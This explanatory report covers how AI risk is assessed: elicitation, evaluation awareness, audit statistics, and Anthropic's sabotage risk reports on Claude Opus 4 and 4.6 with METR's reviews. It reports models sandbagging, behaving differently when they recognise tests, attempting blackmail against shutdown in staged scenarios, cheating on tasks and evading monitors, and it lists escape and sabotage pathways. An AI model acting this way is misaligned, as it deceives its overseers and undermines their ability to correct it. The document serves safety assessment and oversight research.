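Elicitation means using prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts to draw out what a model can do. If it is weak, a model can fail a test it could have passed. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When another team built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. An assessor who relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

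The higher of the two scores is the better estimate of what the model can do, because weak elicitation cannot explain a valid success. Averaging the two would therefore make no sense. EFSA has a comparable practice for chemicals in food, often basing an assessment on the single study that gives consumers the most protection.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not strong evidence that the model lacks an ability. Mougan and colleagues give a failed test more weight if the test is much easier than the real task. Their example is HonestCyberEval, which gives the model the segment of code that contains the flaw. A model that clearly fails with that much help is unlikely to succeed against a real target, where it would have to find the flaw first. The two positions are compatible if the test helps the model more than better elicitation could. Better elicitation has produced a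 jump from 5% to 71%, so an assessor should want a wide margin.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, testers only need to find what attackers could get out of the model, and they can try to stay ahead by testing a version without safety training. They lose this advantage if attackers steal the model. In the Hong trial, weak elicitation was partly what the researchers wanted to measure, because beginners often use models poorly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result much. Misalignment is harder to test for, because a misaligned model might use abilities that no tester had found, or deliberately do badly on the test (sandbagging).

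Lack of time also weakens elicitation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra before its release, according to NPR. OpenAI had agreed to five, and according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time available. A low score after four days of work is weaker evidence than the same score after 20, so an assessor needs to know the time spent as well as the score.

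### Evaluation awareness

Another problem with alignment audits is that the model may recognise them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits that it might be in a test, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models, according to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines an audit only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises studies on both sides. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being tested, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming came from recognising the tests. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that such reasoning had only limited effects on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight models, which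 anyone can download. The effect can also go in opposite directions in different models, according to work cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 by "steering", which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the subject, reports that suppressing features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing much less and misbehave more, moving its behaviour towards that of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the newer model's good behaviour may therefore have depended on its suspicion that the situation was artificial. However, other researchers have found that steering in unrelated directions can match the effect of steering against test awareness, so some of the change might come from the disturbance itself.

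Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, show that a model's refusal rate also varies with what it thinks the test is for. They chose the 55 harmful requests that most often led Qwen3-32B, an open model, to mention testing, and collected 500 responses to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

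These are correlations, and a more alarming request might make the model both suspect a test and refuse. Giving every request equal weight narrows the gap in refusal rates between no awareness and awareness of a safety test from 45 percentage points to 35, but does not rule out that explanation. If suspicion causes even some of the refusals, a safety test that the model can recognize would overstate how often it refuses in ordinary use.

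An assessor cannot tell whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model might also act on a suspicion that it never states, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that monitoring its outputs would systematically miss this. The LessWrong post reports that Mythos behaved as though it recognised tests without any sign of this in its written reasoning. In another experiment, researchers trained models on documents describing how safety tests work, and the models then scored as safer on those tests without mentioning the tests.

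Audits still have some value despite these problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Evaluation awareness makes a clean result weaker evidence, but how much weaker varies by model, and nobody can yet measure it well.

### What a clean audit is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that amount matters. Suppose that before an audit, an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous trait. The audit comes back clean 95% of the time if the model lacks the trait, and 60% of the time if the model has it.

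Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the trait, and 60 of those would pass the audit. The other 900 would lack it, and 855 of those would pass. Of the 915 models that pass, 60 have the trait, so a clean audit lowers the chance only from 10% to about 6.6%.

If the audit misses the trait 10% of the time, ten dangerous models pass, along with the same 855 safe ones. The chance that a passing model is dangerous then falls to 10 in 865, or about 1.2%.

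The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a finding. It is the probability of the finding if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. For the weaker audit, the ratio of a clean result is 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63. The starting odds of 1 to 9 (0.111) become 0.070, which is again a chance of 6.6%.

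| | Audit misses the trait 60% of the time | Audit misses the trait 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Chance of the trait after a clean result | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a bad result | 8 | 18 |
| Chance of the trait after a bad result | 47% | 67% |

Even the weaker audit is informative when it finds something, because it raises few false alarms. A bad result increases the chance of a problem from 10% to 47%. But an audit that has caught real problems is not necessarily reassuring when it finds none.

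How much a clean result lowers the estimated risk depends almost entirely on the miss rate. Even if the weaker audit never raised a false alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous would still be 6.3% after a clean result. Evaluation awareness can turn a good audit into a weak one. Suppose the audit misses every dangerous model that recognises it as a test and 10% of the rest. If five in nine dangerous models recognise it, the overall miss rate is 5/9 + (4/9 × 0.10), or 60%. Repeating the audit would then add little evidence, because the same models would probably recognise it again.

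The same method applies to the Hong trial. A trial of that power would find no significant difference about 64% of the time if access to models doubled the odds of success, and about 95% of the time if access made no difference, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 0.67, which is closer to 1 than the weaker audit's 0.63, so the trial's result is slightly weaker evidence than that audit's clean result. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely would lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without them.

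An assessor usually has to estimate an audit's miss rate. One way is to train a model to have a known trait and see whether the audit finds it. Researchers call such a model a model organism. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that produces a marker when it infers that it is being tested, but has been trained not to mention the test in its reasoning. Researchers can use it to check whether a method detects unstated awareness. A planted trait may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so it is safer to treat a miss rate measured this way as a minimum.

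## Arguing from the evidence to a conclusion

An assessor has to explain why test scores, audits and incident records, taken together, indicate that a catastrophe is unlikely. That explanation can be wrong even if every finding is correct. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers set out this kind of explanation in a safety case, and Anthropic's risk reports have much the same structure.

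### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a main claim, such as "this model will not secretly sabotage safety research". Its author divides the claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. The case also needs an argument for why each piece of evidence supports its claim. Authors tend to leave this argument out because the connection seems obvious to them.

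For example, Anthropic claimed in its 2025 pilot report that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks. Some of the evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the second. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. The argument is that a model that gives itself away in a test would probably do the same in a real attempt.

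A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument connecting them. The claim would be false if somebody found that Opus 4 had repeatedly concealed complex sabotage. The evidence is open to doubt because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model could do. The argument is open to doubt because Opus 4 might be bad at hiding a long, complex plan but good at hiding a simple one, in which case even an accurate SHADE-Arena result would be a poor guide to simple sabotage.

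An author who finds a defeater can refute it, narrow the claim, or acknowledge the doubt and leave it unresolved. Anthropic did all three in the pilot. After each general claim, it discussed whether the model could have distorted the evidence through deliberate deception, and gave reasons for thinking this very unlikely. It narrowed its claim about dangerous goals by conceding that Opus 4 might still behave badly in rare, isolated contexts. It also admitted that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation for the sabotage tests, and left that problem unresolved.

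### Three kinds of argument

A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a certain harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. The first argument depends on capability tests, the second on monitoring and security (often called "control"), and the third on alignment audits and knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

Anthropic originally planned to make all three arguments separately, according to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot. The attraction is that if one argument fails, the other two still hold. But none of them was good enough for the models of 2025:

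- Inability was already doubtful for simple sabotage. Without monitoring, Bowman said, models were smart enough to cause a decent amount of harm.
- Control was clear in principle, but he thought no leading developer had all the infrastructure it would need, partly because of trade-offs with privacy and response time.
- Alignment "almost works". Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out rare cases in which an unusual context throws a model off its normal behaviour.

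The team therefore made a few dozen smaller claims and combined them differently for each risk pathway. Most of the work was asking who would see it if a model did some particular strange thing, whom they would tell, and how soon anyone would respond. This took about six months and meant talking to hundreds of people. It also uncovered a security detail that nobody had been tracking, and the argument for two or three pathways depended on it.

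Another reason Bowman gives for calling the result a risk report is that "safety case" often implies, in other fields, rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, neither of which AI safety has.

### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

The pilot's first general claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It made mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic, called software functions that did not exist, and tried to receive payments into accounts it had invented. It made clear errors on long tasks even in programming, where Anthropic had worked hardest to draw out its abilities. Earlier models had been unreliable too.

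A model could in theory pretend to be unreliable. Anthropic answered that its intensive training of Opus 4 for reliability would make this difficult, and that pretending would be self-defeating because staff give an unreliable model less access. Opus 4's performance also fitted a gradual trend across models. If it were faking, models would have had to jump from being truly unreliable to being highly reliable and willing to hide it.

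The second claim was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. The first claim partly supported this one, because a model that makes frequent mistakes will also make mistakes when it tries to be secretive. Besides SHADE-Arena, Anthropic tested whether the model could deliberately do poor research without a weaker monitor noticing, and whether it could plan around intermittent oversight. Opus 4 did badly enough on all three tests to support the claim, though weak elicitation might explain some of its failures.

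The third claim was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The main evidence was an alignment audit with well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. The audit found that in extreme staged scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. But it nearly always described openly what it was doing, and the goals it pursued came mostly from the scenario. Anthropic concluded that the model was imperfectly aligned but had no consistent hidden aim.

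These three claims are not fully independent, because each relies at least partly on Opus 4's limited capability. Anthropic trusted its audit partly because it thought Opus 4 was too unreliable to fool the audit, and it trusted fairly simple monitoring for the same reason. A more capable model could therefore weaken all three claims at once, and Anthropic expected that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments and safeguards.

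### Nine pathways

For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity). It then rated the reassurance each mitigating factor gave about that pathway as strong, moderate or weak.

| Pathway | Frequency and complexity | Lack of dangerous goals | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other strong or moderate factors |
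|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread deliberate underperformance in safety research | High, low | Strong | Weak | Humans still closely involved |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate | |
| Hidden flaws in code that help later models | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary security |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Moderate, moderate | Strong | Moderate | |
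| Leaks that damage the developer | Low, low | Moderate | Weak | |
| Escape to outside computers | Low, high | Moderate | Strong | Limited stakes; security; limited skills |
| Lasting unauthorised operation inside the company | Moderate, high | Moderate | Weak | Limited skills |
| Research sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Limited use there |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High, moderate | Strong | Moderate | Limited use there |

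Which of the general claims matter for a pathway depends on how complex the required actions are and how often the model must take them. The first two claims imply that if a pathway requires a difficult action, the model will probably fail or give itself away. If a pathway requires bad behaviour in thousands of unconnected conversations, the model needs a goal that persists across them, which the third claim makes unlikely. The three claims give little reason to rule out a pathway that needs only one simple action.

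### From evidence to conclusion: sandbagging

The first pathway is sandbagging, or deliberately performing poorly, on a large amount of safety research. Opus 4 might write faulty code, explore unpromising ideas or take longer than necessary. Each is easy to do and looks much like an honest mistake. But to have catastrophic effects, the model would have to sandbag very often without doing obviously worse on safety work than on its other work.

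The argument depends mainly on the model's lack of dangerous goals, which Anthropic rates as a strong factor. A persistent motive could cause this harm, but Anthropic thinks its audit would have found a trait of that kind. The audit might have missed rare misbehaviour, which doesn't matter much here because one strange conversation could not cause the harm.

A moderate factor was that people still took part in every critical part of the research. Anthropic estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed to carry out a particular experiment or safeguard. Tripling the time would be a serious delay, but staff could still do the work. The estimate covers only the speed of the work. In its review, METR pointed out that a model might also steer researchers towards the wrong questions, which would waste their time even if they worked quickly.

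Monitoring was only a weak factor. It seemed fairly likely to catch a model that sandbagged regularly and wrote about its intentions, but sandbagging is so simple that a model may not need to reason about it in writing. Anthropic also rated its test of research sandbagging as weak, because elicitation for such tests is difficult. The conclusion that the pathway is low-risk therefore depends more on the audit than on anything else.

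### From evidence to conclusion: leaks

In the fifth pathway, Opus 4 publishes internal documents or code. This takes little skill, so the general claims about complex tasks don't help rule it out. Evidence that the model lacks a persistent motive doesn't help either, because it might need to happen only once, and one unusual conversation could be enough to cause it.

Anthropic still rated the lack of dangerous goals as a moderate factor. In simulations, Opus 4 had leaked information to expose wrongdoing only in very extreme cases, such as executives knowingly letting thousands of people be poisoned. Anthropic also ran a small test in which it gave the model instructions like those it gets for programming work, and the model found documents that appeared to show severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. It leaked nothing in any of the 110 runs, ten for each of 11 scenarios.

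The model leaked nothing in 110 test runs, which puts the 95% upper limit on its leak rate in such scenarios at about 2.7%, by the statistical rule for incident-free records. The true limit is probably higher, because ten runs of the same scenario are not ten independent tests. Such situations should be much rarer in real use than in the tests, but the model has many conversations, and a few leaks could do serious damage. The other four factors, including monitoring and ordinary security, were all weak.

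Anthropic concluded that a leak was the most likely way for Opus 4 to cause a significant incident. It rated this risk low because the harm would be limited, whereas it rated the risk from sandbagging low because sandbagging was improbable. The leak rating also depends on Anthropic's unusual assumption that its own success lowers catastrophic risk, since a leak raises that risk only if the assumption is true. Readers who doubt it have less reason to include the pathway at all.

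### A verdict without a number

Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage by Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise one. It was also not confident how the pathways ranked by expected harm.

This avoids false precision, but Anthropic states no rule for turning one strong factor and three weaker ones into a "low" risk, or nine low risks into a "very low" total. Two readers could therefore agree with every rating in the table and still differ greatly on how likely a catastrophe is.

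Anthropic was more specific about what would undermine the verdict. It said the verdict depended on its findings on capabilities, alignment and safeguards, so a substantial change in any one of them could greatly increase the risk. It also listed particular claims that the verdict needed, with events that would cast doubt on each. One was a new method that let a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests. Another was a critical safety task done almost entirely by models, with no expert checking the work in depth. Writing down such defeaters in advance makes them harder to explain away later.

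### What changed for Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer base its case on the model struggling after tens of minutes, because Claude Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not always reliably. It had also reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked dangerous skills. In one test, it made a piece of software run 427 times faster, exceeding Anthropic's 300-fold threshold, which was equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. The company described its case for ruling out that the model had reached the next capability threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model".

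The argument therefore moved towards alignment, with four general claims in place of three:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous coherent goals.
2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
4. Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult while the safeguards are in place.

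The first three correspond closely to the chance of a dangerous trait before the audit, the audit's result, and its miss rate, which determine how much weight a clean audit deserves. Only the fourth is mainly an argument from inability, and it is meant to show that the safeguards are adequate.

For the first claim, Anthropic cited its experience with Claude Opus 4.5, a similar model that people had used widely without signs of a persistent hidden aim. It also argued that its training tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power. To check this, it asked Opus 4.5 to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking. The model failed to score a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. Anthropic had also found it difficult to create models with coherent or subtle misalignment on purpose, which suggests that small accidents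 in training would seldom create them.

The third claim had more direct evidence than its counterpart in the pilot. Anthropic had by then tested its auditing methods on several sets of deliberately misaligned models. An automated auditor detected seven of ten odd behaviours without human help. In another exercise, it rated all four subtly misaligned models worse than comparable ones. In a third, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. However, these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had extensively trained only one of them to make its bad trait hard to find.

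On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, a higher rate than recent models had. Anthropic argued that a model with this success rate would almost certainly be caught if it had a real hidden goal, because it would have to succeed repeatedly. This is a good argument about a campaign of sabotage, but a weaker one about a single act.

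Anthropic was also more explicit about the kind of misalignment it could not rule out. It considered it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 had a coherent dangerous goal, one that the model would pursue across many situations while trying to avoid discovery. But it assumed that the model might have rare forms of context-dependent misalignment, in which it takes on a dangerous goal only in narrow circumstances. To contain these, Anthropic relied on safeguards and on the difficulty of spreading a bad goal unnoticed from one conversation to many others.

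The pathway ratings changed in the same direction. In the eight pathways that remain when leaks are excluded, Anthropic kept its ratings for lack of dangerous goals the same, lowered seven of its ratings for other factors and raised none. For example, its rating for human involvement in safety research fell from moderate to weak, and its estimate of the possible slowdown rose from triple to quadruple. Its rating for limits on government use of the models fell from strong to moderate. For unauthorised operation inside the company, Anthropic no longer listed limited skills as a factor.

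The overall verdict was still "very low but not negligible". That could be right, since the phrase covers a range of probabilities and the earlier risk may have been near the bottom of it. But without a number, a reader cannot tell whether the risk had grown.

### METR's objections and Anthropic's replies

METR reviewed both arguments and agreed with both verdicts, but disputed many of the steps. None of its objections was "critical", meaning likely to change the main conclusion. The final version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had three "significant" objections, which created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion, and nine minor ones. An earlier version had six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The number fell mainly because Anthropic revised its report.

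One of the minor objections was that readers could not tell which evidence the conclusion depended on. For instance, Anthropic gave three reasons for its second claim about Opus 4 without explaining which mattered most. Its list of load-bearing claims only partly answers this objection. A reader learns that the verdict depends on the alignment audit, but not which of the audit's tests could fail without changing the verdict. Anthropic provided a similar list for Opus 4.6, and METR thought it should also have included the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model on a large scale with weaker safeguards.

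METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with a secret motive would need a strategy for hiding it, and that Opus 4 could not work one out without leaving signs in its written reasoning. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy. Not writing about its goals could be "instinctual", or training could have taught the model not to.

Training had given Opus 4 some incentive of this kind. Anthropic disclosed in the pilot that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Anthropic discovered an internal miscommunication about this only when METR asked for details. It revised the report and moved away from the practice with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

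In February, Anthropic relied on a narrower claim. It accepted that a model's written reasoning can leave out important information, but argued that the model cannot use that information in long, step-by-step thinking. The model has to process anything it leaves out within the internal computation that produces each word, which allows only much simpler reasoning. As evidence, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was apparently not hiding useful information in the exact wording.

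METR was not convinced that mathematics was the right test. Its review of the Opus 4.6 argument has two versions, one based on Anthropic's text of 11 February and the other on a revision of 3 March. The second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), suggests that a decision such as whether to cheat on a task is simple and would benefit more from concealment. METR also had preliminary results indicating that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring without any written reasoning. Anthropic's narrower claim is fairly persuasive about elaborate plots, but it does not cover simple misbehaviour, which is all that sandbagging requires.

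The second significant objection was about evaluation awareness. In the pilot, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 showed clear signs of recognising a test in about 5% of automated audit conversations, and that its behaviour changed little when it did. Anthropic also argued that the model was not reliable enough to hide bad behaviour across hundreds of simulated situations. METR answered that recognising a test might be easy and need no written reasoning, so a model that was weak at complex deception could still do it.

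Anthropic made its tests of Opus 4.6 more realistic by basing some scenarios on real internal work and using data from early deployments. It also ran most of the evaluations its conclusion depended on both with and without suppressing the internal features that might lead the model to think it was being tested. It acknowledged that recognising tests moderately affected the model's behaviour, mainly its willingness to help with misuse, but thought this was not hiding any important problem. METR still expected models to recognise the artificial scenarios, and wanted measurements of how often they did and how much this changed their behaviour. It therefore marked itself "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

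METR had also seen bad behaviour that made it doubt how thorough the assessment was. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than sabotage, but an assessment that misses minor faults may also miss some serious ones.

A third significant objection to the pilot was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of some pathways, mainly targeted sabotage and the corruption of training data. The difficulty of either depends on the precautions in place, and METR thought current models might conceivably be capable of sabotage if there were none. The same precautions could also be counted twice, once as a reason an action is "complex" and again as a mitigating factor.

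METR raised a similar point in February, asking for testable statements of what a model would need to be able to do. It dropped that objection after Anthropic's March revision, along with one other significant objection and six minor ones. It also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim about Anthropic's training methods. But it still thought Anthropic made too few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

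This was part of a new objection that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on Opus 4.6's abilities. The main evidence was a survey that asked 16 staff whether better tools could make the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which left no one who believed it. METR did not know how much pressure the five had felt, but it did not think a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

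### Why METR still agreed

METR doubted some of the evidence for the verdict on Opus 4 but accepted the verdict because the remaining evidence seemed sufficient. Even if the model had been hiding bad intentions, it was too unreliable to carry out most kinds of serious sabotage. METR thought expensive additional software might get it to complete hour-long programming tasks reliably, but that this would still fall far short of the general ability needed to pose a sabotage risk. Earlier models had also shown no sign of bad intentions.

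That reasoning was weaker for Opus 4.6, because METR's second major objection was that nobody had established the limits of the model's abilities. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It wrote that it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

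This is reasonable evidence, but it arrived too late for the decision to release the model. It also has little bearing on a model that waits for a better opportunity, a possibility Anthropic mentioned and considered very unlikely. And ordinary customers do not give a model the kind of access it has inside Anthropic.

METR's doubts did affect its view of particular pathways. It only "mostly" agreed that the risk was low for sandbagging, corrupted training data and government decisions. These are the three pathways for which Anthropic rated lack of dangerous goals as a strong factor, so the case for low risk on them would weaken most if the alignment assessment is not sensitive enough.

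### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases in every industry invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence of safety and tend to overlook or explain away evidence against it. She would rather analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a traditional hazard analysis.

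The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the Nimrod Review of 2009, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger and had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", which is close to the name Anthropic chose.

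Anthropic and METR reason the same way when they take reassurance from the records of earlier models, or from a few weeks without incident. They do so more carefully than the Nimrod's engineers, since both acknowledge that the inference gets weaker as models change. But a new model differs from its predecessor far more than an aircraft changes in a year, so a good record is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft.

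One reply to Leveson is that defeaters, or reasons why a claim might be false, can counter the bias. Listing them for each claim brings part of a hazard analysis into the safety case, as Anthropic's discussions of deception do. But the people who write the case also choose the defeaters and decide when they have answered them. METR thought that Anthropic dismissed one too easily in the pilot by arguing that pretending to be unreliable would serve few strategic purposes. A misaligned model might want to mislead researchers about the pace of progress while it waited for a better opportunity.

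Separate reviewers are a better protection. Without METR's questions about the pilot, Anthropic might not have discovered that its training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. That pressure weakened an argument Anthropic was about to publish.

But reviewers usually start with the developer's argument and mostly see evidence the developer has gathered, so bias can enter before the review begins. In the survey, Anthropic followed up with the five people whose answers were alarming, and METR's account mentions no similar follow-up with the other 11. Checking unwelcome answers more closely than welcome ones will shift the result towards reassurance, even if each check is fair. Errors can also overstate the risk. Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had flaws, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at secret sabotage than its published score suggested.

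Some of METR's recommendations would bring the process closer to what Leveson wants. METR asked Anthropic to predict a model's performance before testing it, to have people try to defeat its review processes, and to set aside some audit methods that nobody may use to improve the model. A developer that has written down its prediction can't easily decide afterwards that it had expected a surprising result.

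## Combining the evidence with probabilities

Anthropic rated nine sabotage pathways as low-risk and the overall risk as "very low", but gave no rule for deriving the overall rating from the nine. Probabilistic risk assessment provides one. The assessor lists the sequences of events that could lead to harm, estimates how likely and how bad each would be, and combines the estimates arithmetically. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and engineers now use it for nuclear power stations and chemical plants. Researchers have begun to adapt it to AI, where there is much less data on failures.

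### From a scenario to a number

The basic formula for one scenario is:

risk = frequency × probability × harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, applies a formula to AI that combines frequency, probability and harm. Frequency is how often something starts a sequence of events that could lead to harm, probability is the chance that the sequence then runs to its end, and harm is the damage if it does. For misuse, the paper splits frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year.

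Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two AI-assisted attacks a year. An attack succeeds only if the model gives useful help (20%), the group then gets into its target (25%), and it does its damage before anyone intervenes (20%). The chance of success is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 1%. If a successful attack costs $5 million on average, the expected loss is 100 × 2 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $10 million a year.

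An event tree shows such a sequence as a diagram that branches at each step. It also includes partial outcomes, such as the 4% of attempts in which attackers get in but defenders stop them in time. A fault tree shows the same sequence backwards, starting from the harm.

Two rules cover most of the arithmetic. If every step is necessary, the assessor multiplies the probabilities, taking each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

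1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so assessors give each one a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Suppose each of the four inputs to the $10 million estimate (groups, attempts, chance of success and cost) has a 90% range from a third of its central value to three times that value, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the 90% range for the annual loss is about $1.1 million to $90 million. The average is about $24 million, because losses can be much further above the central estimate than below it. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the same overly optimistic person supplied every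 input, the range is about $120,000 to $810 million.

### Many small risks

Suppose each of nine independent pathways has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9%. A board that would accept a 0.1% risk might not accept one nine times as large, so it needs to see the total. If it saw only the risk of each pathway, a developer could make every risk look smaller by dividing the pathways more finely.

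Pathways may also be linked, for instance if one hidden goal would lead a model down several of them. This lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, to 0.1% in the extreme case where all nine always happen together. The expected number of catastrophes stays at 0.009 a year, because there would be nine each time.

### Safeguards that fail together

Correlated failures among safeguards are more dangerous. Suppose a harmful action succeeds only if three safeguards all miss it, and each misses 10% of such actions. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1³, or 0.1%, of them.

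Now suppose that a shared fault, such as a configuration error, disables all three 2% of the time. To keep its overall failure rate at 10%, each safeguard must fail in about 8.2% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail is then:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.082³) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2.1%

This is about 20 times the figure for independent safeguards, even though no individual safeguard is worse. Testing each one separately would not reveal the difference.

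Safeguards can fail together, as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed. Workers checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the sealing material around electrical cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems, including some meant to back each other up, because their cables ran close together. AI safeguards can have a similar weakness if they rely on the same data or the same underlying model.

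### Audits that share a blind spot

Findings can also be linked. In the earlier example, the audit passes 60% of dangerous systems and 95% of safe ones, so one clean result lowered the chance of danger from 10% to about 6.6%.

Three clean results from independent audits would further lower the probability that a system is dangerous. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and about 22 of those (100 × 0.6³) pass all three audits. Of the 900 safe systems, about 772 pass all three. The chance that a system with three clean results is dangerous is therefore 22 in 794, or about 2.7%. Multiplying the starting odds three times by the likelihood ratio of a clean result gives the same answer.

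If the audits share a blind spot, so that any system that passes one passes them all, the second and third add no evidence and the chance stays at 6.6%. Evaluation awareness could create such a blind spot, even if three separate teams ran the audits.

A less accurate audit can be more useful than a repeat of a more accurate one. After the first clean result, an independent audit that misses 70% of dangerous systems would lower the chance that the system is dangerous from 6.6% to 4.9%. An assessor should therefore find out how the audits differ before counting them as separate evidence.

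### Bayesian networks

Event trees handle shared causes poorly, because the same fault may affect several branches. A Bayesian network represents each event as a node, with arrows to the events it directly influences. Each node has a table giving the event's probability for every combination of outcomes at the nodes that point to it. For the three safeguards, a node for the shared fault would have an arrow to each safeguard.

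The assessor can then enter an observation and recalculate the other probabilities. If one safeguard has failed, the chance that the shared fault is present rises from 2% to 20%, and the chance that a second safeguard has failed rises from 10% to 27%. If two have failed, there is a 77% chance that the third has too. An assessor who assumed that the safeguards fail independently would still put that chance at 10%, and might wrongly treat the first failure as an isolated problem.

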